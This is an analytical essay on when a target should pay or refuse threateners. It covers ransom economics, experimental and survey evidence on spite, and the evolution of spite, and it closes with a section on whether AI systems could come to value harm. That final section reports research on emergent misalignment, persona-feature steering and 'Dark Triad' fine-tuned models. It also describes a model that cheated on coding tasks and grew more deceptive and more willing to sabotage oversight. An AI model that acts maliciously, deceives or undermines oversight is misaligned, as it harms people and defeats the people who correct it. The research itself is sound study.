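Sandler and Arce model a similar problem for a government that has to make one offer to a terrorist group without knowing whether its members are hardliners or moderates. Moderates would settle for less, but they gain by posing as hardliners if this gets them the larger offer. Suppose moderates want 10 and hardliners want 60. If hardliners are offered only 10, they turn to violence that does the government 40 in harm, while an agreement would be worth 70 to the government before subtracting the offer. The smaller offer is then better for the government if the chance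 of facing hardliners is below (60 − 10)/(40 + 70 − 10), or 50%.

That offer satisfies the moderates but leaves the government fighting the hardliners. Sandler and Arce think this conflicts with the government's aim of ending the violence, although below the threshold the larger offer would leave it even worse off. If the smaller offer is zero and the only benefit of an agreement is the violence it prevents, their formula simplifies to d/h, the demand divided by the damage.

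A target who can't tell bluffers from undeterred threateners could pay a few threateners at random. In the worked case, a bluffer stays away if the chance of payment is below 12.5%. Paying 12% of the time would therefore prevent some of the harm from undeterred threateners without attracting bluffers. The target's average loss to each undeterred threatener would be 92.8 instead of 100.

That saving is easily lost, because a chance of payment can attract new threateners. The threatener with g = 14 stays away from someone who never pays, but approaches if the chance of payment is above about 3%, and would carry out the threat whenever he isn't paid. One such newcomer for every 13 undeterred threateners would cancel the whole saving.

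### What the threatener does with the money

A ransom can also pay for the next kidnapping. Jenkins says that Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while guerrillas in Argentina could make that much or more from a single kidnapping. He suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy.

Suppose every unit the target pays causes e units of further loss. Paying everyone then costs d(1 + e), and the threshold becomes d(1 + e)/h. If e is 0.5, refusing is cheaper as long as fewer than 60% of potential threateners are undeterred. If e is 1.5 or more, paying is never cheaper.

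The value of e depends on whose losses the target counts. The victims of the next attack will mostly be strangers to the hostage's family, but some may be citizens of the country whose government paid. So a family can reasonably pay where its government would refuse. American policy has allowed for this in practice, since it forbids the government to make concessions but was never meant to stop families from paying.

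A threatener who values harm is more likely than one who wants money to spend a payment on causing more harm. Selective payment sends money to exactly those who value harm. With q at 10% and e at 1.5 for undeterred threateners, the average loss from paying them is 10, the same as from refusing everyone, even if no ordinary threatener gets paid.

### If threateners break their word

The d/h threshold assumes that a threatener who gets his money holds back. The threatener with g = 30 has a reason not to.

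Let r be the chance that an undeterred threatener keeps his word if paid. On average, paying him prevents only a share r of the harm he would have done, so refusing everyone is cheaper as long as q is below d/(rh). If r is 80%, the threshold for q rises from 40% to 50%. If r is below 40%, refusing is cheaper even if every potential threatener is undeterred.

Some ransomware gangs protect their reputations so that later victims will pay. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models victims who pay only if they expect a good chance of getting their files back. When the attacker cares enough about reputation, the model has an equilibrium in which victims pay, provided they can afford the ransom and value the files at more than it. Cartwright and colleagues wrote in 2019 that criminals often returned files, although their evidence was anecdotal. The University of Calgary, for example, recovered its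 files after paying $20,000.

This is evidence about criminals who want future payments. A threatener who plans to make only one threat has no future income to lose.

A threatener can also hold back after being paid, then return with another demand. If he collects 40 twice, the threshold doubles to 80%. If he collects it three times, the target has lost more than she would have lost from the harm itself.

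### If losses don't add up

Averaging losses over potential threateners makes sense if each threat is separate and a loss of 100 is two and a half times as bad as a loss of 40, but neither condition always holds.

Some harms can happen only once. Suppose 20 people know a secret whose publication would do 100 in harm. Each could threaten to publish it, and each has a 10% chance of being undeterred by refusal. The chance that at least one publishes is about 88%, so the expected harm from refusing them all is about 88. Adding up the expected harm from each person separately would give 200, which is too high because once one of them has published the secret, the others can do no more damage. Paying all 20 would cost 800.

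Other losses become disproportionately worse as they grow. A firm that could absorb a loss of 40 might go bankrupt if it lost 100. If its owners regard bankruptcy as four times as bad as paying 40, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%.

Several threateners may also want incompatible things. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a "threat auction", in which extortionists threaten the same target and compete by making larger threats. The target can't give in to them all, so some may carry out their threats even if she is willing to give in. The essay tentatively concludes that such auctions wouldn't work well, because giving in would leave the target increasingly worse off, which makes refusal more attractive.

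### Extreme harm at a small probability

As the harm h grows and the demand d stays fixed, the threshold d/h approaches zero. If the harm is 1,000,000 and the demand is still 40, the threshold is 0.004%. If one threatener in 10,000 is undeterred, the average loss is 100 from refusing and 40 from paying, so paying is better under the formula.

At this scale, even a tiny chance that paying leads to the harm can reverse the result. Suppose that one in 5,000 of the threateners who approach a known payer does the harm after being paid, either by accident or because he breaks his word. That adds 200 to the average loss from paying, bringing it to 240. Refusing now leads to a much smaller average loss, although the harm is just as bad and just as many threateners are undeterred.

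When the harm is extreme, the size of the demand hardly matters, and the better policy is the one that makes the harm less likely. Paying stops some people who would otherwise have carried out the threat, but it also attracts people who would have stayed away and funds whatever they do next. If paying raises the probability of harm even slightly more than it lowers it, a worse harm strengthens the case for refusing. Nobody can estimate probabilities of one in 10,000 or one in 5,000 for threats of this kind with much confidence, so a calculation that recommends paying because the harm is enormous may depend on a guess about those probabilities.

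A target might decide to refuse most threats and give in only when the threatened harm is extreme. Threateners who knew this would make extreme threats. Those who expected her to give in would also expect never to carry out their threats, so making a large threat might be little worse for them than making a small one.

If the harm counts as infinite, both policies have infinite expected loss, because neither reduces the chance of harm to zero. The target therefore can't use expected loss to choose between them. She can still compare the two probabilities of harm, but d/h is now zero and no longer helps her choose.

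## How common a taste for harm is among people

In the worked case, refusing everyone minimizes losses only if q, the undeterred share of potential threateners, is below 40%. Researchers can't directly count undeterred people, because someone who would attack a refuser may never have made a threat. Instead, they have studied how often ordinary people, many of them students, harm others without gaining anything material.

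Estimates of how many people will destroy a stranger's money in experiments run from zero to well over half. The experiments give people different options, and people destroy money for different reasons. A player may enjoy it, expect the stranger to do the same to him, or think the stranger has more than he deserves. Of these motives, only enjoyment gives him a reason to harm someone who has done nothing to him and has nothing he resents.

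### The joy-of-destruction game

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, introduced an experiment called the joy-of-destruction game. It works as follows:

1. Two players who don't know each other's identity each earn some money by filling in questionnaires about magazine adverts. Chance decides whether a player gets one, two or three questionnaires, so neither can expect to earn more than the other.
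2. Each player decides how much of the other's money to destroy, from nothing up to 80 cents, without knowing what the other is choosing. Destroying money costs nothing and earns nothing.
3. Each player finds out how much he has lost, and the same pair plays again.

Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played one of two versions of the game. In the open version, which lasted ten rounds, players could see how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, which lasted eight, each player could also lose up to €1.60 by chance, and players learned only their total loss. Unless that total was very high, they couldn't tell whether their partner had caused any of it.

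Players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Those who had earned less destroyed no more than the rest, so envy is an unlikely explanation. Players in the hidden version also did not destroy more after a heavy loss. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to pleasure in being nasty, though they accept that some players may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to.

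Because destroying money is free, the game detects even a very weak taste for harm. In the open version, destruction soon became rare, then jumped in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. The prospect of losing 80 cents in the next round seems to have restrained many players. Most threateners risk far more than that, but an online extortionist whom nobody can identify faces a risk more like that of the hidden players.

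Forty students make a small sample of only 20 pairs, but later experiments have also found a good deal of destruction. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. The studies included several kinds of game in which players could reduce somebody else's income with no prospect of making money from it. Players did so at about 30% of opportunities and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible.

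The 30% figure is a share of decisions, so it doesn't show how many people have a taste for harm. It could come from 30% of players destroying money every time or from all of them doing so 30% of the time, and it includes destruction out of revenge or envy. Destruction was most common, at 60% of decisions, in "vendetta" games, where two players take turns and can pay to take money or chances of winning from each other. It was least common, at 14%, in cooperation games where players could punish one another and retaliate when punished.

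### Fear, envy and spite

An older experiment, reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2000), shows how much destruction a sense of unfairness can produce. People bet in groups of four, and the experimenters then gave extra money to two members of each group, chosen only by the alphabetical order of their surnames. Everyone could see who had received it. Players could then pay between 2 and 25 pence to destroy each pound of another player's money, and about two-thirds of them did.

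Someone who pays 25 pence to destroy another person's pound must value each pound the other person loses at 0.25 pounds or more of his own money. In the worked case, refusal stops deterring a spiteful threatener at 0.15, so it would not deter many of these players. But most of them had a grievance or a fear. Players who had missed out on the gifts considered whether others deserved their money. Zizzo and Oswald think those who had received the gifts expected to lose money and burned other people's in return.

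Players in the joy-of-destruction game may destroy money out of fear, though not out of a grievance about gifts. In a version by Abbink and Herrmann (2011), players met only once and paid one unit of money for every five they destroyed. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these experiments, reports that 25.8% of players destroyed money when they could hide it and 10% when they couldn't. Of those who did, 56.3% in the hidden condition and 85.7% in the open one expected their partner to destroy theirs. So about 11% of all players in the hidden condition, and between 1% and 2% in the open one, destroyed money without expecting their partner to do the same. Some of those who did expect it may have been spiteful too, since a spiteful person may well assume that other people are the same.

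Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, separated these motives by putting the same 300 students, all Czech or Slovak, in three different situations:

1. Two students each had 60 Czech crowns, worth about €2.30, and decided at the same time whether to destroy 30 of the other's. It cost them nothing. Each then estimated how likely the other was to have done it, and could earn a reward for a good estimate.
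2. Each student got a new partner and decided what to do if that partner had destroyed money in the first situation, and what to do if the partner hadn't.
3. Each student had only 30 crowns and could destroy 30 of the 60 belonging to somebody in another session, who had no way to affect the student's money.

A spiteful student would be expected to destroy money every time. A reciprocal student, who wants to treat others as they treat people, would destroy money only when the partner has done so. A student who dislikes inequality would also destroy the richer stranger's money in the third situation, because that makes the two equal.

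| Type | Partner who destroyed money | Partner who didn't | Richer stranger who couldn't | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Destroys | Destroys | Destroys | 1.7% |
| Reciprocal | Destroys | Doesn't destroy | Doesn't destroy | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Destroys | Doesn't destroy | Destroys | 6% |
| Never destructive | Doesn't destroy | Doesn't destroy | Doesn't destroy | 45.3% |

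The other 2% made choices that fitted none of these types.

The spiteful group had only five students, so the true share among students like these could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%. The group may also include students who only wanted to finish ahead of their partner, since Staněk and colleagues didn't try to distinguish them from people who enjoy harm. Destroying money was free, and some of the five might have stopped if it had cost them anything.

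In the first situation, the usual form of the game, 26 students destroyed money. Five of them were spiteful and 15 were reciprocal. An experimenter who ran only that part and attributed all the destruction to spite would have overestimated the number of spiteful students about fivefold. Staněk and colleagues also tested whether students destroyed more when they could hide it, and found no significant difference. Their sample was large enough that they would very probably have detected an effect as big as Abbink and Herrmann's.

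Staněk and colleagues' method may have affected their numbers. They asked players in advance what they would do in each possible case, and they had the same people take part in several versions of a game. According to Karakostas and colleagues, players destroy more under the first practice and less under the second. It isn't clear which effect was larger in this study.

The reciprocal students, nearly half of the sample, would harm someone who had harmed somebody else, even though they gained nothing by it, but would leave a peaceful stranger alone. A refusal to pay isn't an attack, so a threatener with this attitude may not want to punish it unless he already has a grievance against the target.

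### When only one side can destroy

Experimenters can remove the fear of attack more simply by letting only one player destroy money. Jeon and Mago describe four experiments that did this, in which 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5% of players destroyed money.

In Abbink and de Haan's "first-strike" game, players built up earnings over several rounds and could pay in any round to "deactivate" their partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings and prevented retaliation. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In a simpler game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of players struck when both could, and 4% did when only one could. When players could defend themselves instead, most of those who had struck first chose defence.

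These differences are far too large for spite to explain, because a spiteful player would strike a helpless partner at least as readily as a dangerous one. They also suggest that a target has reason to avoid looking dangerous to the threatener. A promise to retaliate might pose a danger to him, but a policy of refusing to pay does not.

The 11% and 15.5% figures are harder to dismiss, since these players had nothing to fear. They are well above the 1.7% in Staněk and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a player in a one-sided game counts as destructive after destroying money once, while Staněk and colleagues counted students as spiteful only if they did it at every opportunity. Someone who does it once may be curious or bored. Jeon and Mago mention an experiment in which players destroyed much less when they had something else to do, and another in which destruction disappeared if players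 hugged before the game. A taste for harm that disappears this easily seems unlikely to sustain someone through a kidnapping.

Most of these games also offer no way to be kind. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, point out that a player who can only destroy money or do nothing may choose destruction because it is more interesting. They let 346 people recruited online give up points to raise or lower a partner's score by three times as much. Overall, participants tended to be generous, but less so after hearing that others had been spiteful than after hearing that others had been kind, though the partner and these reports were fictitious.

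Watson and colleagues also suspect that the published figures are too high because experimenters are less likely to publish a study that finds no spite. Karakostas and colleagues looked for such a bias and didn't find one. If anything, unpublished studies seemed to find more destruction.

Acting in a group makes people more destructive. Bauer and colleagues (2024), whose work Jeon and Mago describe, ran the game with more than 10,000 people, including students, adolescents and representative samples of adults. Destruction rose from about 4% when people decided alone to about 13% when they decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to one member. The rate fell again when others could observe the choice or the group had to discuss its reasons.

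Sharing responsibility probably makes each member of a group feel less guilty, which is a more likely explanation than people enjoying harm three times as much in company. Less guilt lowers c, which matters to a target as much as a rise in g would. A gang member may carry out a threat that he would have dropped if acting alone.

How common a taste for harm is also depends on circumstances. In an experiment with herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing paid to reduce a stranger's income, compared with 23.3% of those from better areas. The gap remained among herders who didn't expect to lose money themselves, at 22% and 7%. An estimate based on European students may therefore be too low for people who have lived with scarcity and competition.

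### What people say about those they dislike

Surveys suggest that a taste for harm is much more common than the one-sided games do. Psychologists have proposed that traits such as sadism, spitefulness and callousness share a common core, which they call the Dark Factor. The paper *Dark Factor of Personality* describes how they used samples totalling more than 165,000 people to choose questions that measure it. The shortest version of the questionnaire has 16 questions.

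*What is malevolence?*, a forum post about dark traits, reports how more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered this 16-item version. Nearly 17% agreed (10.3%) or strongly agreed (6.4%) that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% agreed or strongly agreed that they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two.

Taken literally, these answers describe people whom refusal would almost never deter. Someone who would take one punch to inflict two values the other person's pain at least half as much as he dislikes his own. Someone willing to share another person's damnation values it about as much as he dislikes his own. Both ratios are far above the threshold of 0.15.

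But agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and few respondents can have given serious thought to an eternity in hell. "I'd take a punch" may just be a vivid way of saying they dislike someone very much. Some people give silly or careless answers. *What is malevolence?* suggests as many as 4% of respondents might have been insincere, but argues that people have more reason to hide such wishes than to invent them. The survey could therefore overstate or understate how common these wishes are.

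A 2021 German household survey asked a milder question, which may be easier to interpret. About 12% of people agreed to some degree, on a seven-point scale, that they take revenge if they suffer a serious wrong. A much larger share of students, 45%, were willing to repay destruction with destruction in a game, perhaps because it involved about one euro and no risk.

The Dark Factor also varies between societies. *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of 1.7 million people in 183 countries that found higher scores where corruption, inequality, poverty and violence were worse. The link is modest, and the analysis can't easily show whether bad conditions make people callous or callous people make conditions worse.

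### Hatred of particular people

A sixth of people may want somebody to suffer, while only one or two in a hundred harm a stranger whenever they can. These results are compatible because the survey questions are about "some people" and "someone I did not like", so respondents can think of a violent ex-husband or a hated politician. Players in an experiment know nothing about the person whose money they can destroy, and have no reason to hate that person.

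Hatred can affect a large share of the population even if any given person is unlikely to hate any given acquaintance. If everyone has 300 acquaintances, and one person in six wants three of theirs to suffer, the chance that a given acquaintance wants a particular person to suffer is only one in 600. But if the hatred is spread evenly, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of a person's 300 acquaintances wants them to suffer.

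*Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, a 2024 paper on the evolution of conflict, offers an explanation of why people single out others in this way. If two people's interests are opposed, one can benefit from the other's losses, so it may be worth giving something up to cause those losses. People rarely benefit from a stranger's losses, but they often believe they would benefit from those of a rival or an enemy, and even a mistaken belief can make them want to do harm.

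People can also have a taste for harming a particular group. Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied adolescents in eastern Slovakia who could destroy the money of either a member of their own ethnic group or a member of the Roma minority. According to Jeon and Mago, those who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim was Roma. Those whose peers were peaceful treated the two groups almost alike. Voters in the United States are also more spiteful towards political opponents, although one experiment found this among Hillary Clinton's supporters but not Donald Trump's. Trump's supporters were more spiteful in general.

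Group membership alone doesn't seem to make people more willing to harm outsiders. When experimenters divide players into groups arbitrarily, the players are no more destructive towards the other group than towards their own. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction against outsiders in joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, but no clear effect across all the games they examined.

A target therefore needs to consider why a threatener would choose her. A ransomware gang that attacks any company with weak security knows almost nothing about its victims, so the figures for strangers are more relevant. But a former partner or a sacked employee may have chosen his target because he hates her, so q among the people likely to threaten her could be many times higher than in an experiment.

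### How a taste for harm can evolve

Evolutionary theory also gives reasons to expect spite to be rare and aimed at particular victims. Harming somebody at a cost to oneself looks like a trait that natural selection should remove, since both individuals end up with fewer surviving offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1970 that it can nevertheless spread under certain conditions. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour if

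−C + RB > 0.

Here C is the number of surviving offspring the individual loses through the behaviour, B is the behaviour's effect on the recipient, and R is how closely the two are related. B is negative for a harmful act, so if the act also reduces the individual's own surviving offspring, the rule can hold only if R is negative too.

Relatedness can be negative because it is relative. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, compare the victim with the bystanders who benefit when the victim does badly. Let Q₁ be the probability that the victim shares the attacker's gene and Q₂ the probability that a bystander does. In their model, where individuals compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation, relatedness is

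R = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂).

This is negative only if the victim is less similar to the attacker than the bystanders are.

Suppose an insect gives up one surviving offspring to deprive a rival of three, and bystanders' offspring fill the four freed places. If the bystanders have a 50% chance of sharing the insect's gene for spite and the rival doesn't carry it, carriers of the gene gain two places on average and lose one. R is −1 and the rule gives −1 + 3 = 2, so spite spreads. If the rival is as likely as the bystanders to carry the gene, R is zero and the rule gives −1, so spite dies out.

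For spite to evolve in this way, an organism must be able to tell close relatives from others, and the harm must free up resources that its relatives then get. The harm must also be large compared with what the organism loses by inflicting it. Even then, an organism could often do more for its relatives by helping them directly. Some bacteria meet these conditions. *Parallels and promising directions* (Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir, 2018) describes bacteria that die to release a toxin that kills unrelated strains, leaving more resources for their relatives.

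Hamilton and others also suggested that animals in small populations might evolve to harm their neighbours indiscriminately. Patel and colleagues show that the attacker benefits too, so this isn't really spite. In a population of ten, the attacker gets about a tenth of the benefit from weaker competition, which can be more than it loses by attacking. In a population of a million, it gets almost none. An animal that defends far more territory than it can use is probably making room for its own offspring, though it may look spiteful.

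Watson and colleagues distinguish evolutionary spite, which reduces the number of offspring the spiteful individual has over its lifetime, from psychological spite, in which a person wants to cause harm for its own sake and accepts a short-term loss to do so. Most human spite isn't evolutionary spite. A biologist might call vengefulness selfish if it discourages mistreatment, but a vengeful man still values the harm, so a target who refuses him is in just as much danger either way.

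Psychological spite can evolve in more ways than evolutionary spite. It may be a side effect of a useful willingness to punish cheats. It can also spread when individuals mostly need to do better than those around them. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which selection depends on how each individual does against its opponent, not how it does in the population as a whole. Spite can succeed in this model because someone who gives up 1 to make an opponent lose 3 ends up 2 ahead of that opponent, whereas in standard models he is just 1 worse off.

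Spite can also survive if spiteful individuals mostly meet others who aren't spiteful, since they then do harm without suffering much of it. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen when individuals change both whom they deal with and how they behave. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In this model, spite is rare until prejudice reaches a certain level, then suddenly becomes common. When selection is strong, spite is less common in a population of 100 than in one of 10 or 20.

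These models help explain why people rarely harm strangers for no reason but often want to harm rivals, since a rival's loss is more likely to benefit them or their relatives. They don't predict what share of people will be spiteful. Two of the conditions that favour spite, small groups and intense local competition, seem more typical of village feuds and criminal gangs than of university laboratories.

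### From ordinary people to threateners

Someone who makes threats for a living is unlikely to be typical. Suppose that 2% of people would harm a stranger for its own sake, and that they are ten times as likely as others to consider making threats. They would then make up about 17% of potential threateners. To reach 40%, they would have to be about 33 times as likely. But if their share of the population is 15%, close to the highest figure from the one-sided games, they would only have to be about four times as likely. Nobody has measured how much more likely they are, and this could easily matter more than the differences between experiments.

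The same calculation overstates the danger in another way, by treating anyone with a taste for harm as undeterred. A player who destroys a stranger's money risks nothing, but a kidnapper has to find a victim, hold her and avoid prison. Only someone with a very strong taste for harm would do this with no hope of a ransom.

Games with small stakes also don't show how people behave when the stakes are large. Some players destroy one euro of someone's money as a prank, and many of them would be horrified at the thought of hurting a hostage. Others may see no point in destroying a stranger's euro but be willing to kill in a feud. As the harm grows, a spiteful person gains more from it and a person with a normal conscience becomes more reluctant to cause it, but the games can't measure which effect grows faster.

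The prevalence of psychopathy might seem to offer a more direct estimate. *What is malevolence?* cites an analysis of 16 samples, totalling 11,497 adults, which put it at about 4.5% of the general population (uncertainty range 1.6% to 7.9%). The figure was 1.2% (range zero to 3.7%) with the most widely used clinical checklist, which gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour.

But psychopathy mainly involves callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness, and callousness lowers c without necessarily raising g. In the Dark Factor survey, nearly 12% of people disagreed that hurting others would make them very uncomfortable. That is some evidence of how credible their threats would be, but very little evidence of whether they would attack someone who was never going to pay.

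Even less is known about people with power, who can do the most damage. The same analysis found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives but also advertising workers. *What is malevolence?* argues that people with dark traits are more likely to seek power and perhaps better at keeping it, especially in dictatorships. It warns that self-report tests are nearly useless for identifying the most dangerous people when much is at stake, since such people have strong reasons to lie and may be good at it. A ruler has soldiers to carry out his threats and no police to fear, so c and k may be so low for him that a mild taste for harm is enough.

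## Whether AI systems could come to value harm

Evolution and experience lead some people to enjoy causing harm. An artificial intelligence (AI) system gets its dispositions mainly from training, in which an automatic process repeatedly adjusts the system so that its behaviour scores better on some measure. Training could push a system toward valuing harm even if its developers did not intend it.

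Malicious text, harmful action and a preference for harm are different things. A system can write a plan to enslave humanity and do nothing about it. It can delete someone's files because it misunderstood a request, obeyed a bad one or was pursuing some other goal. A system with a stable preference for harm chooses harm in many different situations, even when it gains nothing else and has a harmless alternative. Only such a preference makes g greater than zero.

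Software can find and contact people for almost nothing, and may lose very little by carrying out a threat. If c and k are both close to zero, refusal would fail to deter even a system that valued harm only slightly.

### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could favour spite. One is that spite gives an agent a bargaining advantage by making its threats credible. They expect training to favour spite in this way if it includes many games like Chicken, where an agent does well when its opponents believe it will never swerve. Training reinforces whatever made the opponents swerve, which could include a real desire to see them lose.

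Training can also reward harm directly. Suppose developers let two agents compete and keep only the one with the higher score. Agent A has 10 points, agent B has 12, and A can give up 1 point to lower B's score by 4. If A does so, it wins 9 to 8. If the developers had judged each agent by its own score, A would have lost a point and gained nothing. After many such contests, the surviving agents may treat lowering other agents' scores as a goal in itself.

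A system that learns by copying people may learn their desire for revenge. If a human demonstrator often retaliates when it does him no good, a system that wants revenge will imitate him accurately, so training favours that desire. People also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain in a negotiation comes at the other's expense. A system that copied the way they bargain could become hostile even if none of the people it learned from were spiteful.

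The remaining possibility is that a system learns something useful and applies it too widely. Suppose agents in training cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so no agent carries out the punishment, and training never makes it milder. The same rule could do enormous harm among agents that sometimes make mistakes. A simple desire to punish wrongdoers may also be easier to learn than a calculation of when punishment is worthwhile.

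These arguments about what training would favour all depend on how developers train a system. Today's chatbots learn mostly by predicting human text and then by producing answers that people or programs rate highly. Imitation and faulty generalisation therefore seem more relevant to them than competition between agents.

A system could also come to pursue harm through a programming mistake. Training adjusts a system to raise a score, and a misplaced minus sign can make it lower the score instead. In 2019, a bug of this kind affected a language model that OpenAI researchers were training on human ratings. They had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The same bug reversed a penalty meant to keep the text natural, and the two reversals together left the model's English fluent. The researchers were asleep during training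 and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

That model produced whatever earned the lowest marks, which is very different from wanting to hurt people. But the better a measure captures what people want, the more minimising it resembles spite. A capable system trained to minimise an accurate measure of human wellbeing would be a threatener that values harm itself. A target's policy of refusing threats could not have prevented this, because nobody would have given the system that preference in order to extract concessions. Developers would probably notice if they had reversed a whole objective, but might miss an error in one small part of a complicated one.

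### Malicious characters in language models

The best-studied example of faulty generalisation is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. Betley and others discovered it when they further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

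In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with wrong answers on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on right or wrong answers, then asked each copy 44 questions chosen to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the right answers didn't. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

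Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than thousands of written examples. The researchers therefore suggest that the training brought out some representation of a malicious character that the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

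They then looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. Among 2.1 million components, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. One of the most powerful represented what they call a toxic persona. Adding this component to the original GPT-4o's activity, which is called steering, made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies improved their answers.

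*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. To predict text well, a language model has to learn to imitate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them to be the assistant. People who slip security holes into code are more likely than most to be malicious, so training on insecure code shifts the assistant towards a malicious character. If the user in each training example asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

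Marks and colleagues also describe a model borrowing a villain's goal. They started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal it mustn't reveal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal is a cliché of stories about AI catastrophe, and training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where malicious characters come from. They fine-tuned four models whose internals anyone can inspect on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. In one model, steering a single component raised the rate to 62%.

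Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the components responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make the models malicious, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Villains in human writing may therefore be the source of the malicious character without being enough to make a model adopt it.

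The resulting characters usually want power. One component in the study by Vetter and colleagues made a model imagine a united world where everybody worshipped it. A would-be dictator harms people mainly to get his way, so g could be zero even for a system that really had his goals. The tests for emergent misalignment don't distinguish a desire for power from a desire for others to suffer.

It's also unclear how stable the malice is. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and reversed its malice by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. A stable preference might be harder to remove, particularly if the system understood what its developers were doing and tried to resist. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

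### Whether the malice is consistent

If a malicious character were a single, coherent personality, people might be able to identify it by asking the model about itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and recorded how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful. They also showed each version descriptions of a good and a bad AI system and asked which it resembled.

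Versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions, and nearly always identified with the bad system. Versions trained on insecure code (65% harmful answers), bad security advice (97%) or bad legal advice (92%) always identified with the good system. When the insecure-code version was shown one of its most harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked out its own only 14% of the time.

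So a model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it will do. It's also poor evidence of what the model prefers, because a model playing a villain would describe itself as one. All the versions gave harmful answers less often when scored on a single attempt than when scored on the worst of ten, so the same model often gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same question. This is easier to explain if the model sometimes plays a malicious character than if it has a settled goal of doing harm.

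Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to create cruel personalities in AI models. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They fine-tuned seven models on items from personality questionnaires, each paired with the most extreme answer. The training sets ranged from 36 items for one trait to about 140 for all three. They also trained versions on the opposite answers, which gave them 56 models to test.

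The dark models also scored higher on a questionnaire that shared no items with their training. In moral dilemmas where both rules and consequences weighed against the harmful act, models trained on all three traits endorsed it 44.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the original models. Models trained on Machiavellianism alone endorsed it 54% of the time. Their answers also showed much less discomfort at other people's pain. They averaged 2.39 on a five-point scale where lower scores mean taking more pleasure in it, compared with 4.64 for the original models.

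That is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring sadism, but it measures only the models' answers. Lulla and colleagues trained the models to answer questionnaires like psychopaths, then tested them with more questionnaires and imaginary dilemmas. The training generalised to new items, but no test gave the models a chance to hurt someone when doing so would leave them worse off.

The study suggests that creating at least the outward signs of a cruel personality takes little effort. A criminal might do this to make a threatening agent more convincing, just as an extortionist might hire a sadist. The target would then need to deter the criminal.

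### Paying to punish

Games can reveal more than questionnaires if players must give something up to do harm. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had language models and people watch one player split 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round. The observer gained nothing by doing this and had not been harmed by the split.

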